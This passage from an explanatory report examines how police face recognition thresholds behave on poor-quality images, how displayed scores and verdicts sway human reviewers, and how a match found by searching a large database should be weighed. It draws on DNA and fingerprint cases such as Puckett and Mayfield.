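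One possible reason is that the software starts to recognise the defect instead of the face. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) note in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that beyond a certain level of simulated atmospheric turbulence, recognition models begin to treat the distortion as a feature. The software might then give a high similarity score to two strangers filmed through the same haze. An agency can't assume that its threshold fails safely on every kind of bad picture, so it has to find out which of its pictures cause misses and which cause false matches.

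### Asking several matchers instead

Pangelinan and colleagues propose replacing the threshold with the unanimity rule. If the person is in the gallery, different versions of the software should all find the same face. If not, each version can only return a lookalike, and the versions will often return different ones. With clean pictures and the gallery that had one photograph of each man, the ten versions returned an average of 1.00 different people when the right man was in the gallery and 4.33 when he was not.

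On degraded pictures, the rule was right about as often as the ideal threshold, without retuning. It missed more people but accepted far fewer strangers. When the person was in the gallery and all ten versions agreed, the match was correct in at least 97 per cent of cases, even with the worst pictures. In the example of 1,000 poor-quality searches, the rule would return about 110 names, about 96 or more of them correct.

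Unanimous agreement is also similarly strong evidence that the person is in the gallery, whatever the quality of the picture. Based on the figures in the table, it was about 16 times as likely when the person was in the gallery as when they were not for clean pictures, 26 times for 18-by-18 ones and 21 times for 14-by-14 ones. The same ratio for an accepted match under the retuned threshold fell from 500 to less than 2.

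But a ratio of around 20 is modest. If 30 per cent of the people an agency searches for are in the gallery, about nine in ten unanimous results would come from people who are in it. If only 3 per cent are, roughly four in ten would. On clean pictures the rule is much worse than an ordinary threshold, since across the galleries the ten versions agreed on a name for about 6 to 8 per cent of people who were not enrolled. The College of Policing suggests a limit of one in 1,000 for live systems. An obvious next experiment would require both unanimity and a minimum score.

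The rule has no score threshold, but its results still depend on settings such as the number of software versions. With two versions instead of ten, both agreed on a stranger in about 35 per cent of clean non-mated searches in the one-photograph gallery. With more versions, they falsely agreed less often, but the system missed more people in poor pictures. Allowing some disagreement doesn't solve this, because a very poor picture of someone in the gallery can produce as many different names as a clean picture of someone who isn't in it.

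Pangelinan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They degraded good photographs artificially, one defect at a time, whereas real footage combines blur with shadow, odd angles and partly hidden faces. All the men belonged to one demographic group. The ten versions shared a design and training images and differed only in their starting weights, so software from ten vendors might agree more or less often.

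Gallery size is probably the most important limit. The largest gallery had about 52,000 photographs, while NIST has tested with around 26 million. A larger gallery is more likely to include a stranger who resembles the probe so closely that every version matches that person. Testing only Black men made the task harder for a gallery of this size, but not enough to make up for having 500 times fewer photographs than NIST's. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) found that false matches were about ten times rarer across demographic groups than within them.

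Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues offer another approach that needs only one version of the software. If the top-ranked photograph shows the right person, that person's other photographs should rank near the top too. If a stranger came first because of a similar beard or lighting, the stranger's other photographs should rank much lower. The researchers trained a small program to tell the two patterns apart. It worked on blurred and low-resolution probes with recent software, but not with an older system. Their version also needs four photographs of each person in the gallery, and many people in an arrest database will have only one.

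### Recalibrating, filtering and abstaining

Systems that report probabilities have the same difficulty. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were often overconfident, and that dividing a network's raw outputs by a single constant, fitted on labelled images, largely corrected this. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that a correction fitted on clean images lost much of its value as images became more distorted. Groups of networks trained from different starting weights performed best on distorted images, which fits Pangelinan and colleagues' results with ten such networks. Geradts found a similar dependence on image type in forensic face comparison.

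The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on local images. An agency could fit a separate conversion from score to likelihood ratio for each band of picture quality, so that a score of 0.40 counts as stronger evidence in one band than in another. The decision rule can then use the right likelihood ratio, but recalibration cannot separate match and non-match scores that now overlap. If the harm from a false match justifies requiring a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and no score in the worst band reaches it, searches in that band should never return anyone.

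Quality filters deal with the problem earlier, by rejecting pictures that are likely to fail. Bhatta and colleagues (2023) suggest using them, since software can easily estimate blur and resolution. But quality scores predict matching scores only roughly. Ngan (2021), also of NIST, gives the example of eight pictures of people compared with good reference photographs, using a match threshold of 2.0. A filter that required a quality of at least 40 would reject three of the eight, including one that would have matched with a score of 2.32, but would keep a picture with a quality of 48 that scored only 1.38. Recognition software has since become better at handling poor pictures, so filters' mistakes are more noticeable. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency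 all found that low quality scores did not always predict failure.

Filters have another weakness that matters more for the people in the gallery. Testers usually judge a filter by discarding the pictures it rates worst and seeing how far the miss rate falls. Grother explained in an earlier presentation that they leave out false matches because biology as well as poor quality causes them. Two excellent photographs of sisters, for example, can match each other. A filter that does well in such a test prevents misses, but an agency that wants it to prevent false matches has to measure that separately.

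A filter and the unanimity rule are both ways for a system to abstain. Abstaining is useful only if the agency records the outcome as "no usable result". If the system reports "no match" instead, investigators may wrongly conclude that the person isn't in the database.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of test cases into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. For a face search, an agency would run n non-mated test searches and record the highest score in each. When a new search gives a top score of s, the agency calculates

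p = (1 + number of test searches with a top score of at least s) ÷ (n + 1)

The system reports the match only if p is no greater than the maximum allowed false positive rate. If that limit is one in 1,000 and there are 999 test searches, the new score must be higher than all 999. With fewer test searches, p could never be that low, so the system would never report anyone.

The guarantee is that, on average, no more than one non-mated search in 1,000 will return somebody. It holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, but it requires exchangeability, which means that a new non-mated search must be as likely as any of the test searches to produce the highest score, the second highest and so on. New cameras, a larger gallery or a different mix of people would all break that condition. Statisticians can adjust for a change in the mix by reweighting the test searches, but they need to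 know how the mix has changed.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the false positive rate across all non-mated searches taken together, so one group of people can have a rate well above the limit while another has almost none. It also does not limit misses. In Pangelinan and colleagues' data, a limit of about one false positive in 500, set on clean pictures, would have given a threshold near 0.495. On the degraded pictures, the system would have stayed within that limit but missed up to 99 per cent of the people it was meant to find.

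Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to set a threshold from local test searches, but it can't replace them. Every remedy here, including the unanimity rule, needs pictures of people whose identities the agency already knows, taken with the cameras it uses.

### How to run a local test

An agency can do most of this with its own closed cases:

1. Collect probes from cases in which evidence other than face recognition established who the person was. Cases solved by face recognition would leave out the pictures on which it failed. Keep the bad pictures.
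2. Before looking at any scores, sort the probes into a few bands by the number of pixels between the eyes, blur, head angle and lighting. Record the age of the gallery photograph and the person's sex, age and ethnicity.
3. Search the full working gallery twice for each probe, once as it stands and once with every photograph of that person removed. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues used this method to get a mated and a non-mated search from each picture.
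4. Turn the threshold off and save the top candidates with their scores, so that an analyst can work out the errors at any threshold afterwards.
5. Check apparent false matches by hand. Grother notes that high scores between supposedly different people often come from twins, or from one person enrolled under two names.
6. Choose the threshold using half of the people and measure its errors on the other half.
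7. Show the remaining false matches to the agency's reviewers, mixed with correct ones. False matches that pass a higher threshold are harder for people to spot, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026).

The non-mated probes should resemble the people the agency will search for, and the test gallery should have the same mix of demographic groups as the agency's real one. False matches are much rarer between groups than within them, so a test that searched a mostly male gallery for women would make the system look safer than it is for men.

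The number of searches depends on how rare an error the agency needs to rule out. If the true false positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent searches is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for r gives approximately

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. A test with no false positives in 300 searches supports a claim that the rate is below one in 100, with 95 per cent confidence. If the test does find errors, the agency needs more searches to support the same claim:

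| Rate to rule out | Searches needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 475 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,750 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,500 | about 63,000 |

Each search must be for a different person. Ten pictures of one man aren't ten independent tests, because if he resembles someone in the gallery, he will probably do so in most of them. The agency also needs these numbers for each quality band it wants to make a claim about, since an average over good and bad pictures would hide any difference between them.

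Few police forces have 3,000 suitable closed cases for every band. Forces that use the same version of the software and similar cameras could pool their cases. They could also film consenting volunteers on their own cameras, which is easier for non-mated searches because the volunteers don't need a photograph in the gallery.

A smaller test may be enough if the people searched for are often in the gallery. Suppose 300 searches produce no false positives, so the false positive rate could be as high as 1 per cent, and the system finds 90 per cent of the people who are in the gallery. If 30 per cent of the people searched for are in the gallery, at least 97 per cent of reported matches should be right. If only 3 per cent are, as few as 74 per cent of matches could be right, and the agency would need a larger test before relying on the system.

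Measuring misses takes fewer searches, because misses are more common. With about 100 mated searches in a band, the agency can measure the share of people found to within ten percentage points, which is more than enough to detect a fall from 99.8 to 33 per cent. If the software finds almost nobody in the worst band at the threshold the agency needs, the agency should stop searching with pictures of that quality rather than lower the threshold.

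## Decide what the person reading the result is shown

When a search produces a match, the screen usually shows the two photographs side by side, often with a score and sometimes with the candidate's criminal record. Someone then compares the faces and decides whether to pursue the match. Critics argue that the scores mislead people who aren't trained to read them. An officer may read "93%" as a 93 per cent chance that the photographs show the same person. The score may also change how alike the faces look to the officer, whose judgement would then partly repeat the software's result instead of checking it.

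### Random scores and criminal records

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the second possibility on 149 US adults who were not recruited for experience with faces. Each participant saw a surveillance picture of a robbery suspect and three lookalikes whom the researchers had found online, all presumably innocent. A mock search program randomly assigned the lookalikes "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In another task, with different faces, the program showed a random personal detail about each lookalike instead of a score.

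| Shown beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5 per cent |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8 per cent |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6 per cent |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2 per cent |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2 per cent |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6 per cent |

A higher score made a face look more like the suspect to people, but it had no detectable effect on whom they accused. A criminal record did have an effect, and the man who had one received about half of the accusations. An agency that worries about displaying scores should therefore worry at least as much about the other information on the screen.

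Race confounds the comparison between scores and criminal records, because the faces were white in the first task and Black in the second, and 69 per cent of the participants were white. People find faces of other races harder to compare, and harder judgements are easier to sway. All three scores also look high to someone who reads them as marks out of 100, and a score of 40 might have made people more doubtful.

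About 74 per cent of participants picked one of the three men. Everyone in the first task saw scores, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing them makes people more willing to accuse somebody. That possibility matters most to an innocent person in the gallery, who could be wrongly accused.

### What a verdict does to the reviewer

Many systems also give a verdict, such as "match". For *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers a booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Half the pairs showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told the label came from a computer or from a human. The labels were right half the time.

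| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 per cent | 19 per cent |
| "Same person" | 72 per cent | 25 per cent |
| "Different people" | 66 per cent | 17 per cent |

The labels changed how much resemblance people required before accepting a match, but did not make them noticeably worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones. In effect, reviewers have their own threshold, and seeing the software's verdict shifts it. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a person or a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's.

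The effect was modest, with ratings on a seven-point scale differing by an average of 0.39 points between the two labels. But police reviewers mostly see pairs the software has already picked out, so they are nearly always in the position of someone told "same person".

These figures can be used in the earlier formula for the harm from a false match. If a wrongful arrest is 10,000 times as bad as the time spent on a review, and reviewers accept 19 per cent of wrong matches, a false match is about 1,900 times as bad as the review. If they accept 25 per cent, it is about 2,500 times as bad, so the label alone would justify requiring a likelihood ratio about a third higher. Both acceptance rates are far higher than the one in ten the earlier example assumed for careless reviewers, though these were untrained people looking at pairs chosen for their difficulty.

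Poor viewing conditions strengthen the software's influence. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the software's verdict when the faces wore masks. If blur has the same effect, reviewers will defer to the software most on the pictures where its scores are least informative. Haste also increases reliance, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Telling reviewers in a training manual to make up their own minds is therefore unlikely to be enough.

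### People with an accurate assistant

Random labels are unrealistic, since good software is usually right. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) based their labels on a real system's results and added a few deliberate errors. Participants first judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with help. They knew the system was right 97.6 per cent of the time.

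One group saw only the labels "same" or "different", and its average accuracy rose from 75 to 83 per cent. A second group also saw a similarity score and improved from 76 to 87 per cent. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and both did much worse than they would have by copying every label.

People overruled many correct verdicts while accepting some wrong ones. On the two pairs of different people that the system wrongly called "same", accuracy fell by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 points among people who had no help. Two pairs are too few for a precise estimate. But in a later experiment, the researchers made the system err on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people judged correctly when working alone, and participants still often failed to correct its errors.

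In another experiment, a system that was right only 55 per cent of the time neither helped nor harmed people, even when they did not know its accuracy, apparently because they noticed that its answers were poor. A system that deserves trust nearly all the time is therefore the greater danger, and a well-chosen threshold is supposed to produce such a system.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. In the Metropolitan Police's 2026 deployments, about one live alert in 169 was false. An officer could work for months without seeing a false alert, and would then be poorly prepared to spot one.

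### Evidence for showing the score

Mueller and colleagues' own experiments provide the best argument for displaying a number. Londoners judged 160 pairs of male faces, only 16 of which showed different people. They rated each pair twice, before and after seeing the result from a system that made no errors on these pictures. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold, while another 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

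The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but the group without scores was more inclined to answer "match", which led to more errors on the mismatched pairs. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount whether the software's unseen score was clear or borderline. People who saw scores changed their minds more when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close, which is a sensible way to use it.

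Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing the score. That advice calls for caution because they recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, and the groups already differed in the ratings they gave before seeing each result. They think this is because people without scores quickly learned to expect a match, but the groups might have differed from the beginning.

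The score was also unusually easy to interpret. The researchers had explained its range and threshold, and the system compared one face with one other, as at a passport gate. A detective who sees 93 beside a name may not know the threshold or how many thousands of other faces the software compared. The result supports showing a reviewer an explained score, but it doesn't extend to sending an investigator an unexplained percentage.

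### How lay people read match statistics

The other half of the critique is that people mistake the number for the probability that the match is the right person. In a 1987 study of how jurors reason, William Thompson and Edward Schumann gave students a case in which the suspect's hair matched the robber's, as would the hair of 2 per cent of the population. Some students wrongly concluded that the suspect was 98 per cent likely to be guilty, although 20,000 people in a city of a million would match.

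Likelihood ratios avoid that wording but have their own problems. Kristy Martire and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who read a summary of a theft trial changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule required. Some became less sure of the defendant's guilt when the expert's evidence weakly supported it. This happened mostly when the expert used words instead of numbers.

In 2015 Thompson and Eryn Newman compared three ways of presenting forensic evidence to 541 people: a likelihood ratio, its verbal equivalent, and the probability that a random person would match. Verdicts followed the strength of DNA evidence in all three formats, but followed the strength of shoeprint evidence only when it was presented as a random match probability. People seem to have strong expectations about each kind of evidence, so a format that works for DNA may not work for faces, which people feel able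 to judge themselves.

Jonathan Koehler's 2001 work is the most useful for designing a screen. People found a DNA match more convincing when the expert put the chance of a coincidence at 0.1 per cent than when they heard that one in 1,000 people in the city would also match. The probability is the same, but the second wording makes the reader think of the other people who would match.

### Two arrests after a reported percentage

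In 2024 officers arrested Robert Dillon, who lived near Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, about 300 miles away. Face recognition had reportedly given a 93 per cent match between Dillon and a man on the restaurant's cameras. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The search result connected Dillon to the crime, but its score of 93 cannot be interpreted without knowing the product, the picture and the gallery. The police could have treated the result as a tip and tried to establish where Dillon had been that day. They also had an identification from a photo line-up, which the search may have tainted. It is impossible to know whether they would have acted differently if the screen had shown only "possible match".

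McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames the arrests in Jacksonville on police who treated candidates as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. On that account, the display was at most a contributing cause, because a department that arrests people on a search result will sometimes arrest the wrong person whatever confidence score is shown.

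The percentage seems to have caused more of the harm in Jason Killinger's case. In September 2023, security staff at a casino in Reno, Nevada, detained Killinger because the casino's software had reportedly found a 100 per cent match with a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed a police officer a driving licence and other documents in his own name, but the officer arrested him, apparently suspecting the papers were false. Fingerprints later established that he was not the banned man.

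A face comparison system should never display "100%", even if its scale ends there or it has rounded 99.6 up. Under Bayes' rule, no contrary evidence with a finite likelihood ratio can change a probability of 100 per cent, so an officer who believed the figure would have to discount any documents that contradicted the match. No face comparison justifies that certainty, if only because identical twins exist.

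The officer also arrested Killinger without resolving the conflict between his documents and the result, a mistake unrelated to the score. The documents were easy to check, and the offence was trespassing, so there was little urgency. A rule requiring officers to resolve such conflicts before an arrest would have protected Killinger even with the score on the screen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. This count is a minimum because many people never learn why the police suspected them, and it does not show how often a displayed score contributed.

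### What the UK inspectors found

British police have a trained operator between the software and the investigator, but investigators can still misunderstand the results. An inspection report published by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary on 11 November 2026 found that some investigators mistook search results for evidence. Such results are supposed to be intelligence, which can direct an investigation but needs further enquiries before officers act on it. The report covers only searches of stored photographs.

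Bot Mutiny, which quotes the report, adds that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on results and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users who had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. "Some" and "a small number" are too vague to show how common these problems were, and the inspectors did not attribute the misunderstanding to a displayed score.

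The finding still casts doubt on hiding the number as a solution. An investigator who hears that a trained operator has confirmed a match may trust it more than a bare 93 per cent, because it now appears to have passed two tests. But Howard and colleagues' results suggest that the operator's judgement is partly shaped by the system's match. Even critics misdescribe the result. Bot Mutiny's summary of Big Brother Watch's reaction wrongly calls it a "probability score".

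Ben Russell, head of facial recognition at the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the UK's data protection regulator also found forces' compliance inconsistent and asked them to improve training and make sure staff understood their roles.

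### Choosing a display

**Showing the raw score** gives a reviewer the most information and requires no extra work. It is defensible if the reviewer also sees the threshold and knows the product's scale, as participants in Mueller and colleagues' study did. The score should appear without a percent sign, which can lead people to misread it. However, even random scores changed how similar faces looked to people, and the investigators who later receive the result will rarely know the scale.

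Hiding the score keeps it from swaying the reviewer, but the order of the list still shows which candidates the software ranked highest. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, and more often declared it a match. An agency that hides scores therefore has to shuffle the candidates too.

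Hiding scores deprives analysts of useful information. On the invented scale used earlier, a score of 99 is evidence 100 times as strong as a score of 95, but a trained analyst who cannot see the scores has to treat the two alike. Agencies can avoid most of this loss by showing the score later. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the reviewer record a decision first, then see the score and log any change of mind.

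**Broad bands** could replace exact scores. With three or four bands, a reader would no longer see a meaningful difference between 90 and 92. The bands would have to be based on likelihood ratios for pictures of similar quality, because a fixed band of 90 to 95 would mean something different for a passport photo than for a doorbell camera image. None of the face experiments above tested bands. The research on jurors suggests that verbal labels are risky, because people may read "limited support" as a point in the suspect's favour. Bands also allow a trivial difference in score to move someone from "moderate" to "strong".

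**Show the expected number of false matches.** The screen could tell the investigator how many strangers would score at least as high in a search of this gallery. Koehler's results suggest that this would make people think of the alternatives. Suppose one in a million comparisons between different people scores 93 or more, and so do 90 per cent of comparisons with the right person:

| Gallery | Chance that the person is in it | Strangers expected at 93 or more | Share of such names that are right |
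|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | 0.01 | 90 per cent |
| 300,000 | 20 per cent | 0.3 | 38 per cent |
| 19 million | 60 per cent | 19 | 3 per cent |

The statement "This search will return about 19 strangers who score this high" is hard to mistake for proof. The score is 93 in every row.

Small numbers are more dangerous because a reader who sees "0.01 strangers expected" may conclude that the match is 99 per cent certain, the same mistake the students made about the hair. If there were only a 0.3 per cent chance that the person was in the gallery of 10,000, about 21 per cent of names shown with that figure would be right. The display therefore also needs an estimate of that chance, and a false match rate for pictures of that quality and people of that group, since an average would have badly understated the risk to Black women in the Cognitec test. An agency cannot honestly fill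 in the number unless it has run a local test.

**Send results to a trained examiner first.** The examiner would compare the faces without seeing scores, names or criminal records, and only accepted matches would reach the investigator. The benefit depends heavily on who the examiner is. Take the earlier example of 1,000 searches in which 3 per cent of the people sought were in the gallery, and the software returned 27 right names and about 49 wrong ones. The two middle rows below use Howard and colleagues' acceptance rates, and the last row uses invented rates for a good examiner:

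| Reviewer | Right names passed on | Wrong names passed on | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 49 | 36 per cent |
| Untrained, told "same person" | 19 | 12 | 62 per cent |
| Untrained, told nothing | 19 | 9 | 67 per cent |
| Accepts 90 per cent of right matches and 5 per cent of wrong ones | 24 | 2 | 91 per cent |

Reviewers' skill helps much more than hiding the software's verdict from them, which helps a little. The real figures would probably be worse, because people and software tend to confuse the same pairs of strangers.

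A job title is poor evidence of that ability. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), from a workshop of researchers and practitioners, reports that passport officers made an error on one pair in five, the same as students. Carragher and Hancock report that individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57 to 95 per cent. The workshop participants concluded that an expert is someone who has shown superior performance on the task, whatever their training or experience. They also found that combining the decisions of the best people with those of the best software gave the best results, which is a reason to keep the two judgements separate until both are recorded.

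Agencies are far from meeting this standard. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit that found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Even professional examiners average error rates of about 30 per cent on simulated searches. A blind examiner with that error rate might do harm by making wrong matches seem more credible.

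Mixing known-innocent faces into the list is one way to estimate how often examiners choose an innocent person. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using lookalikes who died before the crime. Suppose every list contains one real candidate and four of these fillers, all equally similar to the probe. If examiners choose a filler in 8 lists out of 100, they are probably choosing an innocent real candidate in about 2 of the 100, because each innocent face is equally likely to be chosen by mistake. The estimate will be too low if the fillers look less like the probe than the candidate does. Fillers also ensure that examiners regularly see faces they should reject, and examiners can no longer assume that the software chose every face on the list.

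The objections to blind examination are cost and delay. An extra day does little harm in most stored-image searches, so a police force could reasonably require a tested examiner to decide whether the faces match before seeing the score. The force could then give the investigator the expected number of false matches instead of a percentage. Live alerts can't wait that long because the person may be out of sight within a minute. The system could at least show the officer the two photographs first, and explain why the person is on the watchlist only after the officer has decided whether the faces match, unless there is a warning that the person may be armed.

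## Weigh a match that came from a search

Once a reviewer accepts a match, an investigator has to decide how much it adds to the case. If police already suspected a man because he had keys to the building, a match with his photograph supports that suspicion, but if his name came from a search of millions of people, the match is the only reason to suspect him. Forensic scientists argued over this difference in the 1990s, when police began searching DNA databases, and part of their reasoning also applies to face matches.

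### The dispute over DNA databases

Laboratories describe the strength of a DNA match by the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person would have the same profile. If that chance is one in a million and police test a single suspect, a coincidental match is unlikely. If they search a database of a million people, they should expect about one coincidental match even if the culprit isn't in it.

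The US National Research Council proposed two remedies. Its 1992 report recommended that laboratories test additional genetic markers after a database hit, and that courts hear only the statistics for those extra markers. Its 1996 report recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of people in the database. After a search of 100,000 profiles, a probability of one in a million would become one in ten.

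In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, Balding and Donnelly (1996) rejected both the 1992 advice and the idea of scaling the evidence down by the size of the database. They assumed that exactly one person in the database matches and that the laboratory made no mistake. The suspect's match then has the same likelihood ratio as if police had tested nobody else. The search also excluded everyone else in the database, which slightly strengthens the case because fewer people could have left the trace.

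They give the example of a database of every person on earth. If exactly one profile matches, that person must be the source. Yet anyone who discounts a match for the size of the database would have to call this one worthless, because a search of everybody is certain to find a match. They also imagine a suspect who was identified for other reasons and whose DNA then matched. The suspect's cunning lawyer insists on a database search, which finds nobody else, and then claims that the search has greatly weakened the case.

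Donnelly and Friedman later argued, in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, that both of the Council's reports had analysed the problem wrongly.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 million people could have left a DNA trace, and before any testing each is equally likely to have left it. One person in a million has the DNA profile found in the trace. Police search a database of one million of the 10 million people, and exactly one man matches.

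The search has excluded the other 999,999 people in the database. Among the nine million people outside it, about nine would match by coincidence. The odds that the man is the source are therefore 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. Two quite different likelihood ratios lead to that answer:

| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this man the source? | about 1 to 10 million | about 1.1 million | 1 to 9 |
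| Is the source somewhere in the database? | 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 to 9 |

Balding and Donnelly's ratio makes the match look overwhelming, while the Council's multiplication makes it look worthless (one in a million times one million is one). Both are correct, but for different questions. The prior odds that the man is the source are a million times smaller than the prior odds that someone in the database is, and this cancels the difference between the ratios. Balding and Donnelly acknowledge that the ratios differ by a factor of the database's size, but they consider only the question about the man relevant because he is the one on trial.

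If police had tested this man alone, they could have expected about ten other people to match, and the probability that he was the source would have been about 9 per cent. The search raised it to 10 per cent. Other evidence would change the result much more. If detectives had already narrowed the possible sources to 100 people including him, the same DNA match would give odds of about 10,000 to 1 that he was the source.

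Some statisticians continued to disagree about the likelihood ratio. In 1999, Stockmarr reached the opposite conclusion to Balding and Donnelly's. *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) proposes resolving the conflict by focusing on the posterior odds, which is good advice for an investigator too.

### The conviction of John Puckett

In 2003 San Francisco police searched California's DNA database for whoever had murdered Diana Sylvester in 1972. Their sample had deteriorated and contained fewer than half the markers that laboratories normally use. It matched John Puckett, a 70-year-old with a history of sexual violence. Type Investigations' *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) reports that no other physical evidence linked Puckett to the murder. The jury heard that one random person in 1.1 million would match, and convicted him.

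The database held about 338,000 profiles. Multiplying 1 in 1.1 million by that number gives roughly 1 in 3, but the jurors never heard that figure. One of them said afterwards that it would have changed the outcome, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*.

The 1 in 3 figure describes how often a search of this database would find somebody if the killer were not in it, not the chance that Puckett was innocent. (The formula for gallery size gives 26 per cent, because some searches would return more than one person.) Estimating the chance that Puckett was the source also requires knowing how many other men could have been. If there were two million outside the database, about 1.8 of them would be expected to match by coincidence. If Puckett was no likelier a culprit than any of them, the probability that he was the source is about 35 per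 cent. If his record made him ten times as likely as the average man, it is about 85 per cent. Courts are wary of using a record in that way, but neither of the two published statistics can replace a judgement about how likely Puckett was to be the culprit compared with the other men.

The 1992 recommendation would probably have ended the prosecution, because the sample had too few markers to provide a second, separate result. Balding and Donnelly had warned about such cases, and thought it wrong to withhold strong evidence merely because the sample was too poor for further tests.

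Prosecutors' standard reply to the argument about database size is that police use the database hit only to justify taking a new sample from the suspect, which the laboratory then compares directly with the evidence. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, has taught this reply in its training. The new comparison catches mix-ups in the database. But if the suspect matched by coincidence the first time, the same markers will match again, so repeating the comparison doesn't make a coincidence any less likely.

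Testing new markers helps to check a match. British police arrested Raymond Easton after his DNA matched a profile from a robbery at six markers, with a random match probability of 1 in 37 million. Easton lived 170 miles away and had a solid alibi, and tests of further markers cleared him.

The dispute has little effect when a full DNA profile matches. In *People v. Nelson* (2008), the California Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to give juries the uncorrected figure, which in that case was one in 930 sextillion. Multiplying it by a database of a million would still leave almost no chance of a coincidence. Prior odds are decisive when a match is weak, as a face match from a poor picture usually is.

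### Where faces differ from DNA

Laboratories can estimate how rare a DNA profile is because they know roughly how common each marker is in the population. Faces have no agreed statistics of this kind, and experts still disagree about which people to include in the comparison population.

Relatives complicate both DNA and face matches. Brothers share more DNA than strangers do, but testing extra markers can distinguish anybody except identical twins. A blurred still of a face has a fixed amount of detail, and once the software has used it, nothing is left to test. A large gallery may also contain several unrelated people who resemble the person in the picture as closely as a brother would.

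Face searches also largely lose the small gain in evidential strength that Balding and Donnelly attribute to excluding everyone else searched. Laboratory errors aside, a person whose DNA profile differs from the sample did not leave it. But a low face score may only mean that the picture was bad, so a search with a blurred image can bring somebody under suspicion while clearing hardly anyone.

The difference between DNA and face searches that causes the most trouble comes later in the investigation, when a witness tries to identify the culprit. People who share a DNA profile by coincidence don't necessarily look alike, so a witness who knows the culprit's face has no particular reason to choose the wrong one. A face search selects people who look like the culprit, so the witness may choose the wrong person because of the same resemblance.

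### The Brandon Mayfield error

A large search can mislead experts as well as witnesses. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The FBI searched the prints of tens of millions of people and obtained 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, two others agreed, and a court-appointed independent expert later agreed too.

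Spanish police told the FBI in April that the prints did not match, and investigators had no record that Mayfield had travelled to Spain. The FBI arrested him anyway and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police identified the print as an Algerian man's.

A 2006 review by the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar. A search this large makes such similarity much more likely, because it picks out the closest prints from hundreds of millions of fingers. The examiners' experience with ordinary pairs was therefore a poor guide to how reliable they would be on this one. The inspector general also found that Mayfield's print had influenced how they read unclear details in the Madrid print. Having more examiners compare the same two prints gave little protection, because whatever misled one could also mislead the next.

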